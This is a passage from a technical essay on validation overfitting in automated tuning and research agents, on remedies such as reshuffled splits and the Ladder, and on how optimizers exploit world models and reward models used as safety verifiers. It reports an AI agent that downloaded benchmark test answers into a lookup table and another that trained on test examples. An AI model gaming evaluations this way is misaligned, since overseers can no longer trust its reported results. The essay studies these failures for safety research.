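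These figures can't show how much the agents overfit, though. Zou and colleagues take the absolute value of each difference, so a better-than-expected test result counts the same as a worse one. Chance alone would produce a positive average difference, even for a model chosen without any validation data. They also record a zero for any test result worse than the starting code's. On a task about training with a privacy guarantee, three of the six agents scored zero in all three runs, and we can't tell from the score whether they had made the model worse.

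### Where agents behave like human benchmark users

Agents are most like human benchmark users when a separate program scores them on thousands of hidden cases and they have no other way to learn the answers. Bertran's main experiments met these conditions, as did AIRA2's runs under its protocol in contests with plenty of data. Overfitting was mild in both, as it was in large Kaggle contests, which impose much the same conditions on people.

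It is much less clear that the agents' human-like knowledge is the reason. The smallest validation set in Bertran's ordinary experiments had 5,000 cases, ten times as many as the largest in the main part of Schröder's study. When Bertran's team used a few hundred cases, it also gave the agents the labels. The most informative comparison, between a research agent that sees only scores and a Bayesian optimization program on the same 500 rows, is therefore missing. An agent's knowledge might help by letting it find a good model in fewer queries, or by leading it to candidates that differ clearly in quality. But if the agent tried many equally good classifiers, the top classifier's validation score would overstate its performance, just as in random search.

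Some benchmarks also place fewer limits on agents than Kaggle does on people. In NatureBench, agents try to beat published results from scientific papers and can query the held-out scoring service without limit. Brilliantov and colleagues followed its rules and counted a task as a success if the best score at any point in the run was high enough. Success rates ranged from 11% to 27%, depending on the agent and the language model. Those rates include any luck in the best score, and the agent never has to choose a final submission before seeing its held-out score.

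The resemblance ends when an agent can access the test answers. In three of the contests that Brilliantov and colleagues used, the standard MLE-bench files contained information that revealed these answers, such as the outlines that agents were supposed to draw around structures in kidney tissue. The researchers repaired these contests before comparing their agent with other systems.

Hiding the labels isn't enough if the agent has internet access. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 20 tasks from recent research and found that it beat the best published result on 11. After reading the code, they judged only six of those successes clean. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. For a task on identifying what a pronoun refers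 to, it downloaded the benchmark's test examples and trained on them in all three runs.

The lookup table gave correct answers to the test questions, so it inflated the test score as much as it could have inflated any validation score. Comparing the two scores therefore would not have exposed it. The team found the problem only by reading the code.

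## Ways to reduce validation overfitting, and their measured effect

The remedies in this section address noise in honestly computed scores, so none of them would have stopped the agent that downloaded the test answers. They change how a search scores configurations, which configuration it returns, when it stops, or how much of each score it receives. More validation data also helps, but people with small datasets often can't get more.

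### New data splits for every configuration

Tuning programs normally score every configuration on the same training-validation split. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, reviewed tutorials and examples for standard tuning software and found that most use or recommend fixed splits. The practice probably comes from paired statistical tests, which compare two classifiers on the same rows so that shared noise cancels out. The team found no published discussion of this reasoning as it applies to tuning.

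Reshuffling draws a new random split for each configuration. This requires no extra training and makes one lucky split less likely to favour a whole group of similar configurations. Suppose a search tries 50 configurations from a family with a true error of 14% and 50 from a family with a true error of 15%, using 500 validation rows. If the split is fixed and all members of a family have the same chance error, independent of the other family's, the worse family looks better in about a third of searches. If the chance errors are instead independent for every configuration, a member of the worse family has the lowest validation error in only about a sixth of searches.

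Reshuffling can also make selection worse in the same example. If the members of a family differ in true quality, the fixed split ranks them perfectly because they all share one chance error. Reshuffling gives each member its own chance error, so a worse member may score higher than the best one.

Nagler and colleagues calculated how each validation scheme affects the noise in scores when the dataset is large. The table gives their results for validation sets containing a fifth of the rows. The second column is the variance of a score relative to its variance under five-fold cross-validation. The last column is the factor by which the scheme multiplies the correlation between two configurations' chance errors.

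| Validation scheme | Relative variance | Correlation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout, fixed | 5 | 1 |
| Holdout, reshuffled | 5 | 0.2 |
| Average of five random holdout splits, fixed | 1.8 | 1 |
| Average of five random holdout splits, reshuffled | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, fixed or reshuffled | 1 | 1 |

Two random validation sets of this size share about a fifth of their rows, hence the factor of 0.2. Cross-validation uses every row for validation exactly once, whatever the folds, so reshuffling should hardly affect it.

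The team also proved a bound on how much worse the selected configuration is than the best one. In that bound, reshuffling can help only if

$$\frac{\sigma}{2m\eta^2} > e,$$

where σ is the noise in a score, m measures how steeply the true error rises around the best configuration, and η is roughly the spacing between the configurations tried. The product $m\eta^2$ limits how much the true error can rise within one such spacing of the optimum, so the noise must be more than about five times that amount. The bound's constants are too large for it to predict actual errors, but a simulation with 10,000 repetitions per setting agreed with its general message. Reshuffling helped when the true error had a flat minimum and the noise was not too strongly correlated between neighbouring configurations. With a sharp minimum or strongly correlated noise, it made the choice worse.

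On real data, Nagler and colleagues ran random searches of 500 configurations on ten two-class tabular datasets and measured AUROC on 5,000 separate test rows. Reshuffling clearly improved the models selected by holdout validation. On average, their test performance was about as good as that of models selected by fixed five-fold cross-validation, which requires training five times as many models per configuration. Reshuffling also strongly benefited the two Bayesian optimization programs, HEBO and SMAC3, and narrowed their lead over random search. With holdout validation, reshuffling may therefore matter more than the choice of search method.

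The benefit of reshuffling depends on the error measure. With log loss, it rarely helped, and on small datasets it usually did harm. A single confidently wrong prediction can change log loss a great deal, and the paper's theory assumes less sensitive losses. The theory also covers only a fixed list of candidates, so it can't explain the gains in Bayesian optimization. Those gains may arise because the surrogate is fitted to scores from many different splits, which averages out some of their quirks. But the splits all come from one pool of labelled rows, so the surrogate could still adapt to whatever is unusual about the whole pool.

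In the reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues, reshuffling improved the choice of configuration under holdout validation with AUROC but widened the gap between validation and test scores. The selected configuration's validation score is therefore still unreliable, and reporting its performance requires a separate test set.

### Choosing the winner differently

Another remedy is to hold a selection set out of the search, then score the leading configurations on it once and choose the best. Because the search did not use this set to propose configurations, adaptation to the validation set gives none of them an advantage in this final comparison.

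Lévesque (2018) tested the use of a separate selection set while tuning support vector machines on 118 datasets. According to Schneider and colleagues, it made the chosen models worse on new data. Nagler and colleagues describe the drawback as a loss of training data, since the models can't learn from the rows in the selection set.

A small selection set also makes it hard to rank candidates reliably. With 100 rows and an accuracy of 85%, a single score has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If two classifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the difference between their scores still has a standard error of 2.5 points. Finalists in a search often differ by less than that, so the final choice among them may be little better than random.

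Lévesque had more success with a method that needs no extra data. The search returns the configuration for which the surrogate predicts the lowest error, rather than the one with the lowest recorded error. Suppose one configuration has a recorded error of 13.4%, but five very similar ones average 15.2%. Another has a recorded error of 13.8%, and its five neighbours average 13.9%. The usual rule would select the first. A surrogate that weighted all six errors in each group equally would predict 14.9% for the first and 13.9% for the second, so the search would return the second.

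This only removes chance errors that neighbouring configurations don't share. If a fixed validation set makes the whole group look better than it is, averaging leaves that error in place. Reshuffling makes some of this shared error differ between configurations, so the surrogate can average it out, and the two remedies should therefore work well together. Lévesque's results, as Schneider and colleagues summarize them, are consistent with this. Reshuffling improved performance on new data, especially with holdout validation, and choosing by the surrogate's prediction could improve it further. But Lévesque inferred the reduction in overfitting from better final performance and didn't measure overtuning itself.

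### Stopping the search earlier

If test error starts to rise while validation error is still falling, stopping earlier should give a better model. In *Overfitting in Bayesian Optimization*, Makarova, Klein and colleagues (2021) tuned a linear model on one small dataset. They ran the search 100 times, each time evaluating 200 configurations with ten-fold cross-validation. The average validation error levelled off, but the average test error of the incumbent kept increasing. XGBoost and random forests overfitted less on the same data.

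The team suggests that validation and test errors were only weakly correlated for the linear model. Randomness in training was also the largest source of variation for that model, so some configurations may have been selected because of a lucky training run, which extra validation rows wouldn't prevent. But the experiment used one fixed test split, so its 100 repetitions can't show whether the rise would have appeared on other test rows.

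Their stopping rule compares how much the search could still gain with how precisely anyone can measure a gain. From the surrogate, it computes a pessimistic estimate of the best error found so far and an optimistic estimate of the lowest error anywhere in the search space:

$$\hat{R}_t = \min_{\lambda\ \text{tried}} \left(\mu_t(\lambda) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(\lambda)\right) - \min_{\text{all}\ \lambda} \left(\mu_t(\lambda) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(\lambda)\right).$$

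Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty after t steps, and $\beta_t$ sets how cautious the estimates are. The search stops when $\hat{R}_t$ falls below s, the estimated standard error of the incumbent's cross-validation score:

$$s^2 = \left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\mathrm{val}}}{n_{\mathrm{train}}}\right)s_{\mathrm{cv}}^2,$$

where k is the number of folds, $s_{\mathrm{cv}}^2$ the variance of the incumbent's error across folds, and $n_{\mathrm{val}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{train}}$ the numbers of validation and training rows in each fold. The second term in the brackets allows for the overlap between the folds' training sets. With ten folds the brackets come to about 0.21, so if the fold errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, s is about 1.4 points. A search whose remaining possible gain is 1.1 points would stop.

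Makarova and colleagues tested the rule on 19 datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows, tuning a linear model, a random forest and XGBoost ten times on each. In more than half of the runs, the rule did not trigger within 200 steps. When it did, it usually saved time without much change in test error. The table compares it with a rule that stops after 50 steps without finding a better configuration. Its figures are average relative changes in test error compared with running all 200 steps, so positive figures are worse.

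| Algorithm tuned | Makarova's rule | 50 steps without improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| XGBoost | +0.2% | +1.6% |

An increase of 0.3% here would raise a test error of 15% to about 15.05%. The rule thus avoided most of the harm caused by cruder stopping rules, but it didn't improve the average model for these two algorithms. Schneider and colleagues similarly found that, with HEBO, it made overtuning less common but didn't reliably produce better models.

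This is less surprising given that the rule's surrogate predicts cross-validation error, so $\hat{R}_t$ estimates how much further that error could fall. The rule can identify when further gains would be too small to trust, but it can't detect that test error has begun to rise. It also needs a surrogate whose predictions have low uncertainty. XGBoost runs stopped early less often than the others, which the team attributes to its nine tuned hyperparameters, compared with three for the other two.

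Without cross-validation there is no s, so someone has to set the threshold by hand. In a later version of the study, the team tried this on four neural-network tasks. A threshold of 0.01 cut running time by at least 90% on all four, but it raised test error by about 8% on one task and almost doubled it on another. With a threshold of 0.0001, test error rose by between 0.5% and 8%, but the time saved ranged from 2% to 82%. A threshold that works well on one task can therefore save little time or substantially increase test error on another.

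### Releasing only clear improvements

An organizer of a prediction contest can't choose when contestants stop, but can decide what the leaderboard tells them. The Ladder, the scoring rule by Blum and Hardt, keeps a record of the best error released so far and uses a fixed step size η:

1. Compute the new submission's error on the hidden cases.
2. If it is lower than the record by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, release it and make it the new record.
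3. Otherwise, release the old record again.

With η = 1 point, five submissions might get these replies:

| Submission | Actual error | Released error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 15% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 15% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 14% |

The second submission was better than the first and the third was worse, but the contestant can't tell which of the two was better. So an attacker who submits random labelings learns nothing from most of the replies.

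The proof counts possible histories, much like the count of one-bit replies for research agents. Errors lie between 0 and 1 and each new record is lower by at least about η, so there can be at most about 1/η records. A list of when the records occurred and what they were describes the whole history in roughly (1/η) log(T/η) bits. A union bound over all these histories gives a sampling error of about $\sqrt{\log(Tn)/(\eta n)}$, and the step size adds an error of η. A smaller step reduces the step-size error but increases the sampling error, and the two balance when η is about $(\log(Tn)/n)^{1/3}$, which is also the size of the total error. This total grows only logarithmically with T, even if every submission depends on all the earlier replies.

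A good η is hard to choose before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt give a second version that requires an improvement of at least one standard error, computed from the rows on which the new submission and the record holder differ. If the two are equally accurate overall and exactly one of them is right on 32 of 500 rows, the required improvement is about 1.1 points. This version has no proven guarantee, because its significance test assumes that submissions don't depend on earlier replies.

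The second version held up well against a stronger form of the majority-vote attack, in which the attacker combined all the random labelings that had set a new record. With 4,000 leaderboard labels, the attacker's final score was no more misleading than the best random labeling's score would have been. Records become rarer as the score to beat improves, so the attacker had only a few labelings to combine.

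Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to re-score 1,785 real submissions from the Kaggle contest on judging photographs. The rankings hardly changed, and only a few places in the top ten switched. When they compared the leading public entry with the next nine on private data, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from it, so most of the differences among the top ten may have been noise. The re-scoring shows that the Ladder does little damage to an honest contest, but not whether it prevents overfitting by real contestants, because that contest had little overfitting to prevent and the contestants had seen ordinary scores rather than the Ladder's.

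The Ladder isn't well suited to Bayesian optimization, whose surrogate model needs scores that show which regions are bad as well as which are good. If most configurations received the same score, the surrogate would have almost nothing to fit. A search that keeps each change that helps and undoes the rest loses much less under the Ladder, because it makes little use of the scores of changes that don't help.

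### Adding noise to each score

Another way to hide information is to add random noise to every score before releasing it. The idea comes from differential privacy, which protects individuals in published statistics by ensuring that changing one person's record barely alters the probability of any output. A search that gets its scores this way can't depend much on any single validation row, which also limits how closely it can fit the validation set as a whole.

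A rough calculation, leaving out constants and logarithms, shows how much noise this takes. Changing one of n rows moves a validation error by at most 1/n. If each reply contains noise with standard deviation ω, the change is at most 1/(nω) standard deviations of the noise. Evidence about the row accumulates over T replies, but because the noise is independent each time, it grows only with the square root of T, to about $\sqrt{T}/(n\omega)$. The theory of differential privacy limits overfitting to about this amount. The noise itself makes each reply wrong by about ω, so the total error is about

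$$\omega + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{n\omega}.$$

This is smallest at $\omega = T^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, where the total error is of the same order. Blum and Hardt cite an earlier efficient method by Dwork and colleagues with a somewhat weaker rate of about $T^{1/5}/n^{2/5}$.

The table compares the rates for 500 validation rows, in percentage points and with constants omitted.

| What the search sees | Rate | T = 250 | T = 10,000 |
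|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, candidates fixed in advance | $\sqrt{(\ln T)/n}$ | 10.5 | 13.6 |
| Exact scores, candidates chosen adaptively | $\sqrt{T/n}$ | 70.7 | Over 100 |
| Scores with added noise | $T^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ | 17.8 | 44.7 |
| Records only, through the Ladder | $(\ln(Tn)/n)^{1/3}$ | 28.6 | 31.4 |

For 250 queries, adding noise cuts the adaptive rate to a quarter. But the adaptive rates with and without noise are both far above the average gap of 2.0 points that Bayesian optimization had without protection on two-class datasets with 500 validation rows. The added noise, at 17.8 points, is also far above that gap and would make scores useless for choosing between configurations that differ by one or two points. The omitted constants could change these figures considerably, but a guarantee against the worst possible search clearly requires much more noise than an ordinary tuning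 program needs.

Adding noise can't protect a validation set indefinitely. The error bound with added noise reaches 100 points when T = n², which is 250,000 queries for 500 rows. Blum and Hardt cite Hardt and Ullman (2014) and Steinke and Ullman (2015) for a limit on all efficient methods, also about n² adaptive queries. Slower methods can have an error that grows only with a power of log T, but they take too long to run. The Ladder avoids the limit because it tries to give an accurate score only for the best submission so far, rather than for every submission.

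AutoML searches that train a model for each query rarely come near 250,000 queries. The limit matters much more when a query takes little compute, such as when a program submits lists of labels without training a model.

### Noisy scores in Bayesian optimization

In the thesis version of their study, Schröder and colleagues tested BO-THO, a form of Bayesian optimization designed to reduce validation overfitting. It uses Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues that draws on differential privacy. In its original form, Thresholdout compares a model's training and holdout scores. If they differ by no more than a threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout rows. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise added.

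Averaged over the 48 classification datasets, BO-THO reduced overfitting to the validation data by 12%, but the configurations it selected performed 0.3% worse on new data. Ordinary Bayesian searches had an average overfitting gap of about 3.1 points on these datasets, so the reduction was roughly 0.4 points. If the loss was about 0.3 points of accuracy, it cancelled nearly all of Bayesian optimization's average lead of about 0.3 points over random search on test data.

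Random search looks better than BO-THO. Its average gap was 2.4 points, against roughly 2.7 for BO-THO, and its test accuracy would have been about the same. The comparison is only approximate because these are rounded averages over very different datasets. Still, the noise seems to have hidden useful information along with chance differences in the scores, whereas research agents did no worse on holdout data when told only whether each model had set a new record. Unlike a language model, a Bayesian optimization program has to learn from the scores which regions are worth searching, so less precise scores can hurt it more.

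## From a validation set to a verifying world model

All the remedies for validation noise assume that the validation rows are a fair sample of the cases that matter. A mathematical model of the world doesn't guarantee this, because it may leave something out.

### The proposal and where it stands

Dalrymple and colleagues, who propose checking AI systems against a world model, give the example of a self-driving car. The world model would describe road scenarios, weather and the behaviour of other road users, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. The verifier would prove that the car follows the rules, or put an upper limit on the probability that it breaks them. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't.

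Everything the verifier proves is relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overstate the range of possible outcomes. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, but a model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must approve the plan for each one.

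They also grade world models and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator is a level 1 world model, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3, and a model with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics is level 4. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests at level 1 to proofs short enough for people to read at level 10. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher, where there is a known limit on how much even a finite run has left unchecked.

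ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has backed a £59 million programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple initially directed. It originally aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. Ammann wrote in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. ARIA had already dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems for the task because it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme now builds tools for formal modelling and proof, and is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It ends in 2027 and may not produce direct evidence about strong optimizers and broad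 world models, so predictions have to rely on related cases.

### How a safety check resembles a tuning search

Suppose an AI system looks for the most useful plan that passes the check. Most parts of a tuning search then have a counterpart.

| Tuning search | Search for a plan that passes |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Plan or policy |
| Validation set | World model and safety specification |
| Validation error | Computed limit on the probability of harm |
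| Query | One run of the verifier |
| Incumbent | Most useful plan that has passed so far |
| Error on new cases | Harm when someone carries out the plan |
| Meta-overfitting | Real probability of harm minus the computed limit |

A plan checked against a world model has no equivalent of a test set. Researchers can score a tuned classifier on new data before anyone relies on it, but the only complete test of a plan is to carry it out. Small trials help, though a plan's worst effects may appear only at full scale.

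The errors also come from different sources. A configuration's validation error is its true error plus an accident a(λ) of the particular rows. A world model's estimate for a plan π has the same form:

$$\mathrm{model}(\pi) = \mathrm{real}(\pi) + b(\pi).$$

Repeating a query changes neither a nor b, since the rows and the model stay the same, and an optimizer can learn either pattern. But a comes from sampling, so it shrinks predictably as rows are added. No such rule exists for b, which can be zero for nearly all plans and enormous for a few. Rebuilding the model from the same assumptions will reproduce the same errors for the same plans.

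A verifier that produces a proof adds no sampling error, because the proof covers every case the model allows. ARIA makes this point about software, where a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to "reward hack" than a set of test cases. Weaker verifiers rely on sampling. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) broadened the programme to include estimates whose guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited computing, provided they incorporate adversarial training. In a finite run, such an estimate can miss rare failures. A search over many plans would then favour plans whose failures the estimate missed, just as tuning favours configurations that score well by chance.

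The safety check has an advantage over tuning because a plan can satisfy a specification completely, whereas tuning always rewards a lower error. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out unbounded specifications for this reason, so that optimization can stop at some point. This helps only partly if the system also searches for the most useful plan among those that pass, because that search continues and may lead to plans that the model should have rejected.

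### One unsafe plan in 10,000

An imaginary chemical plant has four controls with ten settings each, so there are 10,000 possible plans. Turning up any control increases output. The world model predicts the pressure in the main tank by adding up each control's separate effect. When all four are at maximum, it predicts 95 bar, which is below the limit of 100. In reality, this combination sets off a reaction that adds 40 bar and bursts the tank. The model is right about the other 9,999 plans. The unsafe plan passes the check and has a higher output than any safe plan, so any search that tries it will select it.

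A random search that draws T plans independently tries the unsafe one with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^T.$$

| Plans drawn | Chance of selecting the unsafe plan |
|---|---|
| 37 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

An optimizer guided by scores can always find the unsafe plan in 37 queries. It starts from any plan, tries the nine other settings of the first control, keeps the best, and repeats this for the other three controls. After 1 + 4 × 9 = 37 queries, all four controls are at maximum. This works because output rises steadily on the way to the unsafe plan. If output jumped only at one exact combination, without rising beforehand, the scores couldn't guide the search, and the optimizer would do little better than random search.

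Testing the world model on random plans would probably miss the flaw. A thousand random plans would have less than a 10% chance of including the unsafe one.

More data wouldn't fix the model either. Suppose engineers refit it by least squares to unlimited, perfectly accurate measurements spread evenly over all 10,000 plans, including the one that bursts the tank. The extra 40 bar in that plan raises the overall average by 40/10,000 = 0.004 bar. Each control is at maximum in 1,000 plans, and the average over those plans rises by 0.04 bar, which is 0.036 more than the overall average. A model that can only add separate effects therefore raises its prediction for the unsafe plan by 0.004 + 4 × 0.036 = 0.148 bar, to 95.15 bar, and the plan still passes. The engineers would have to add a term for the interaction or widen the model's safety margin for untested combinations.

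Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ε = 0.0001 and 100 steps, that is 99%. This calculation requires ε to hold for the policy that the search selects. In the plant example, the model is wrong about one plan in 10,000, but the search is certain to select a plan that the model is wrong about.

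### Policies and designs that exploit learned models

Researchers had run into this problem in practice well before the safety proposal. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and run. One neural network learned from the robot's experience to predict its next state. A second network, the policy, chose the robot's movements and was trained entirely on the first network's predictions. When the researchers used only one prediction network, the swimming robot's predicted performance rose at the end of each round of policy training while its actual performance fell.

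Ordinary validation data wouldn't have prevented this, because it tests the model on situations like those in its training data. The policy moved toward situations with little data, where the model's errors made the policy look better than it was. Starting the robot from new positions in the same model wasn't enough either, because the model tended to make the same mistakes there.

Kurutach and colleagues instead trained several models on the same data, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. They picked a model at random for each simulated step and ended a round of practice when the policy no longer improved in at least 70% of the models. Performance improved as they increased the number of models from one to 5, 10 and 20. This method works only where the models disagree, so an omission common to all of them would survive. With 20 additive models of the chemical plant, for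 example, the unsafe plan would pass in all of them. After each round, the team also ran the new policy in the robot's actual environment and retrained the models on the results. This repairs errors only after a policy has exploited them, which is acceptable when the worst outcome is that a simulated robot falls over.

Long simulated runs in an inaccurate model are unreliable, so *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) chose their length based on how well the model generalizes.

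Optimizing against a learned model can also produce bad solutions in problems without sequential decisions. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies the design of proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials from a fixed set of past measurements. The usual method fits a network $\hat f$ to the measurements and then repeatedly adjusts a design x to raise $\hat f(x)$. In many of these problems only a small fraction of conceivable designs is valid, so the search easily ends at a poor or impossible design that the network scores too highly.

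Their remedy adds a penalty to the network's training:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[\hat f(x)]\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the measured designs D. To obtain the designs μ in the second term, the method starts from measured designs and takes 50 steps uphill on the network's current predictions. Training then lowers the predictions for the designs it reaches and raises them for the measured ones. The weight α controls how pessimistic the predictions become. The final search also takes 50 steps, so that it stays where training has made the predictions pessimistic. The method gave the best results on four of seven tasks, and results were fairly stable when the team changed the number of steps in the final search. But the protection depends on the search procedure, and a much stronger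 optimizer could move beyond the region where the predictions are pessimistic.

### Two formulas for overoptimization

The most precise measurements come from reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

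They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which amounts to random search with a budget of n. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, a little at a time. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model's answers, the team used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The gain in gold score followed

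$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with separately fitted constants α and β for each method.

In both formulas the true score first rises and then falls. The peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ for reinforcement learning. Past $d = \alpha/\beta$, best-of-n is worse than no optimization. But d grows slowly with the number of answers, from about 2.4 for 1,000 answers to 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods without a separate reward model.

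Simple noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score X̂ is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both follow bell curves and all averages are zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = x] = x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

A higher proxy score then always means a higher gold score on average, just as the luckiest of 250 noisy configurations was still better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy may have learned, for example, that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. However, more training data reduced overoptimization, so the proxies' errors came partly from too few comparisons.

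Regularly retraining the proxy should help too. Under simplifying assumptions, retraining it on fresh human judgements at k equally spaced points during reinforcement learning adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. At each point, people would have to judge the answers that the optimizer had reached by then.

The experiment is somewhat reassuring about stronger systems. When the team optimized a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. But they tried only two sizes. They also warn that neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and that their formulas may fail for systems that can.

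### Results on world models from 2026

Later methods haven't removed the problem. *RENEW* (2026) still describes exploitation as the central weakness of planning in learned models. The survey *World Models* (2026) adds that a model with good prediction scores isn't necessarily the most useful one for training a policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitable error is almost unavoidable. In its definition, a model is exploitable if two policies π and π′ exist with

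$$J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathrm{model}}(\pi') > J_{\mathrm{model}}(\pi),$$

where J is a policy's expected total reward. Suppose the policies on offer include a continuous range in which every action's probability can vary slightly. Unless the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or one of the two rankings is a tie throughout, such a pair exists. The proof looks at small changes of policy. If some change raises $J_{\mathrm{model}}$ and lowers $J_{\mathrm{true}}$, the policies before and after it form the pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

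The theorem doesn't show how harmful the reversals are or how easily an optimizer finds them. A second result limits their size. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. Reality and the model can't disagree about any pair by more than ε each if the planning horizon, in steps, is at most

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

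With ε = 1, the horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The bound depends on the worst error anywhere, however rare. The chemical plant's model gives zero probability to an explosion that is certain to happen, so δ is 1 and the guaranteed horizon is two steps.

These results concern rankings in worlds with finitely many states and actions. A model that overestimated every danger might rank safe plans in the wrong order, but it would never approve an unsafe one. Caution therefore matters more in a verifying world model than correct ranking.

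Exploitation also doesn't always show up in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual rewards on one task, swinging up a simulated two-part pendulum, and found only small differences over 30 test runs. It suggests that the short planning horizon and replanning at every step helped. Replanning lets observations correct the model during the task, but it can't undo an irreversible action.

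### The three kinds of evidence compared

The last column of the table gives the likely conditions for a verifying world model, for which no comparable record exists.

| | Human benchmark reuse | Automated tuning | Learned evaluators | Verifying world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per independent case | About 0.01 on ImageNet, 0.4 in a large Kaggle contest | 0.5 to 2.5 in Schröder's searches | About 17 per policy update in the robot experiments | No natural limit |
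| Feedback per query | One score | One score | A score, sometimes with the direction of improvement | Pass or fail, a probability limit or a counterexample |
| Candidates | Mostly variations on published designs | Settings of known methods | Nearly unlimited, many of them unlike the training data | Any plan the system can describe |
| Aim | A high score, but also a useful method | Lowest validation error | Highest predicted reward | Most useful plan that passes |
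| Main type of error | Sampling | Sampling, plus proxy mismatch in architecture search | Both | Systematic |
| What matters most | Average gap and ranking | Average gap and final choice | Average real performance | A single failure |

The figure of 17 is the 50,000 simulated steps in one policy update divided by the 3,000 real steps that Kurutach's team collected per round. It overstates the contrast in later rounds, when the models had more data. It is also an unreliable guide to the ratio of independent cases, and could be off in either direction, because successive steps of one robot resemble each other.

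A verifying world model could provide much richer feedback than the other settings. Ammann wants the programme's tools to store counterexamples when an attempted proof fails and pass them to AI agents for the next round. This should make valid proofs easier to find. It would also give the agents far more information about the check than the yes-or-no replies in Bertran's experiments, including where the model is permissive.

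### Arguments for each prediction

A strong AI planner might behave more like an experienced engineer than a tuning program. It would know many plans that have worked before, so it could find a good one in a few queries and avoid the strange plans that a model is most likely to get wrong. Research agents whose strategies fit in a few dozen tokens hardly overfitted their validation sets. Gao's larger language model didn't exploit its proxy any more than the smaller one did.

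But a simple plan is no safer than a complicated one if the model's error is systematic. Preferring short descriptions only protects against plans that score well by chance, and the error in the chemical plant is not random. "All controls at maximum" is one of the shortest plans to describe, and it passes the model's check every time. An experienced engineer would avoid the accident only by knowing something about the reaction that the model leaves out.

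The tuning record seems closer to this case in other respects. An AI system can query a world model quickly and continuously, optimize a single score, and use every earlier reply to choose the next query. Under similar conditions, Bayesian optimization had larger gaps between validation and test scores than random search. Late in a search, the remaining plans may also be almost equally useful, so a small error in the model could determine which one is chosen.

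Going by that record alone, though, the damage would be only modest. Typical gaps were a few percentage points, which is tolerable for a classifier. A safety check has to meet a stricter standard, because a check that passes one disastrous plan per 1,000 uses on average will more likely than not pass one within 700 uses.

### Whether either record measures systematic error

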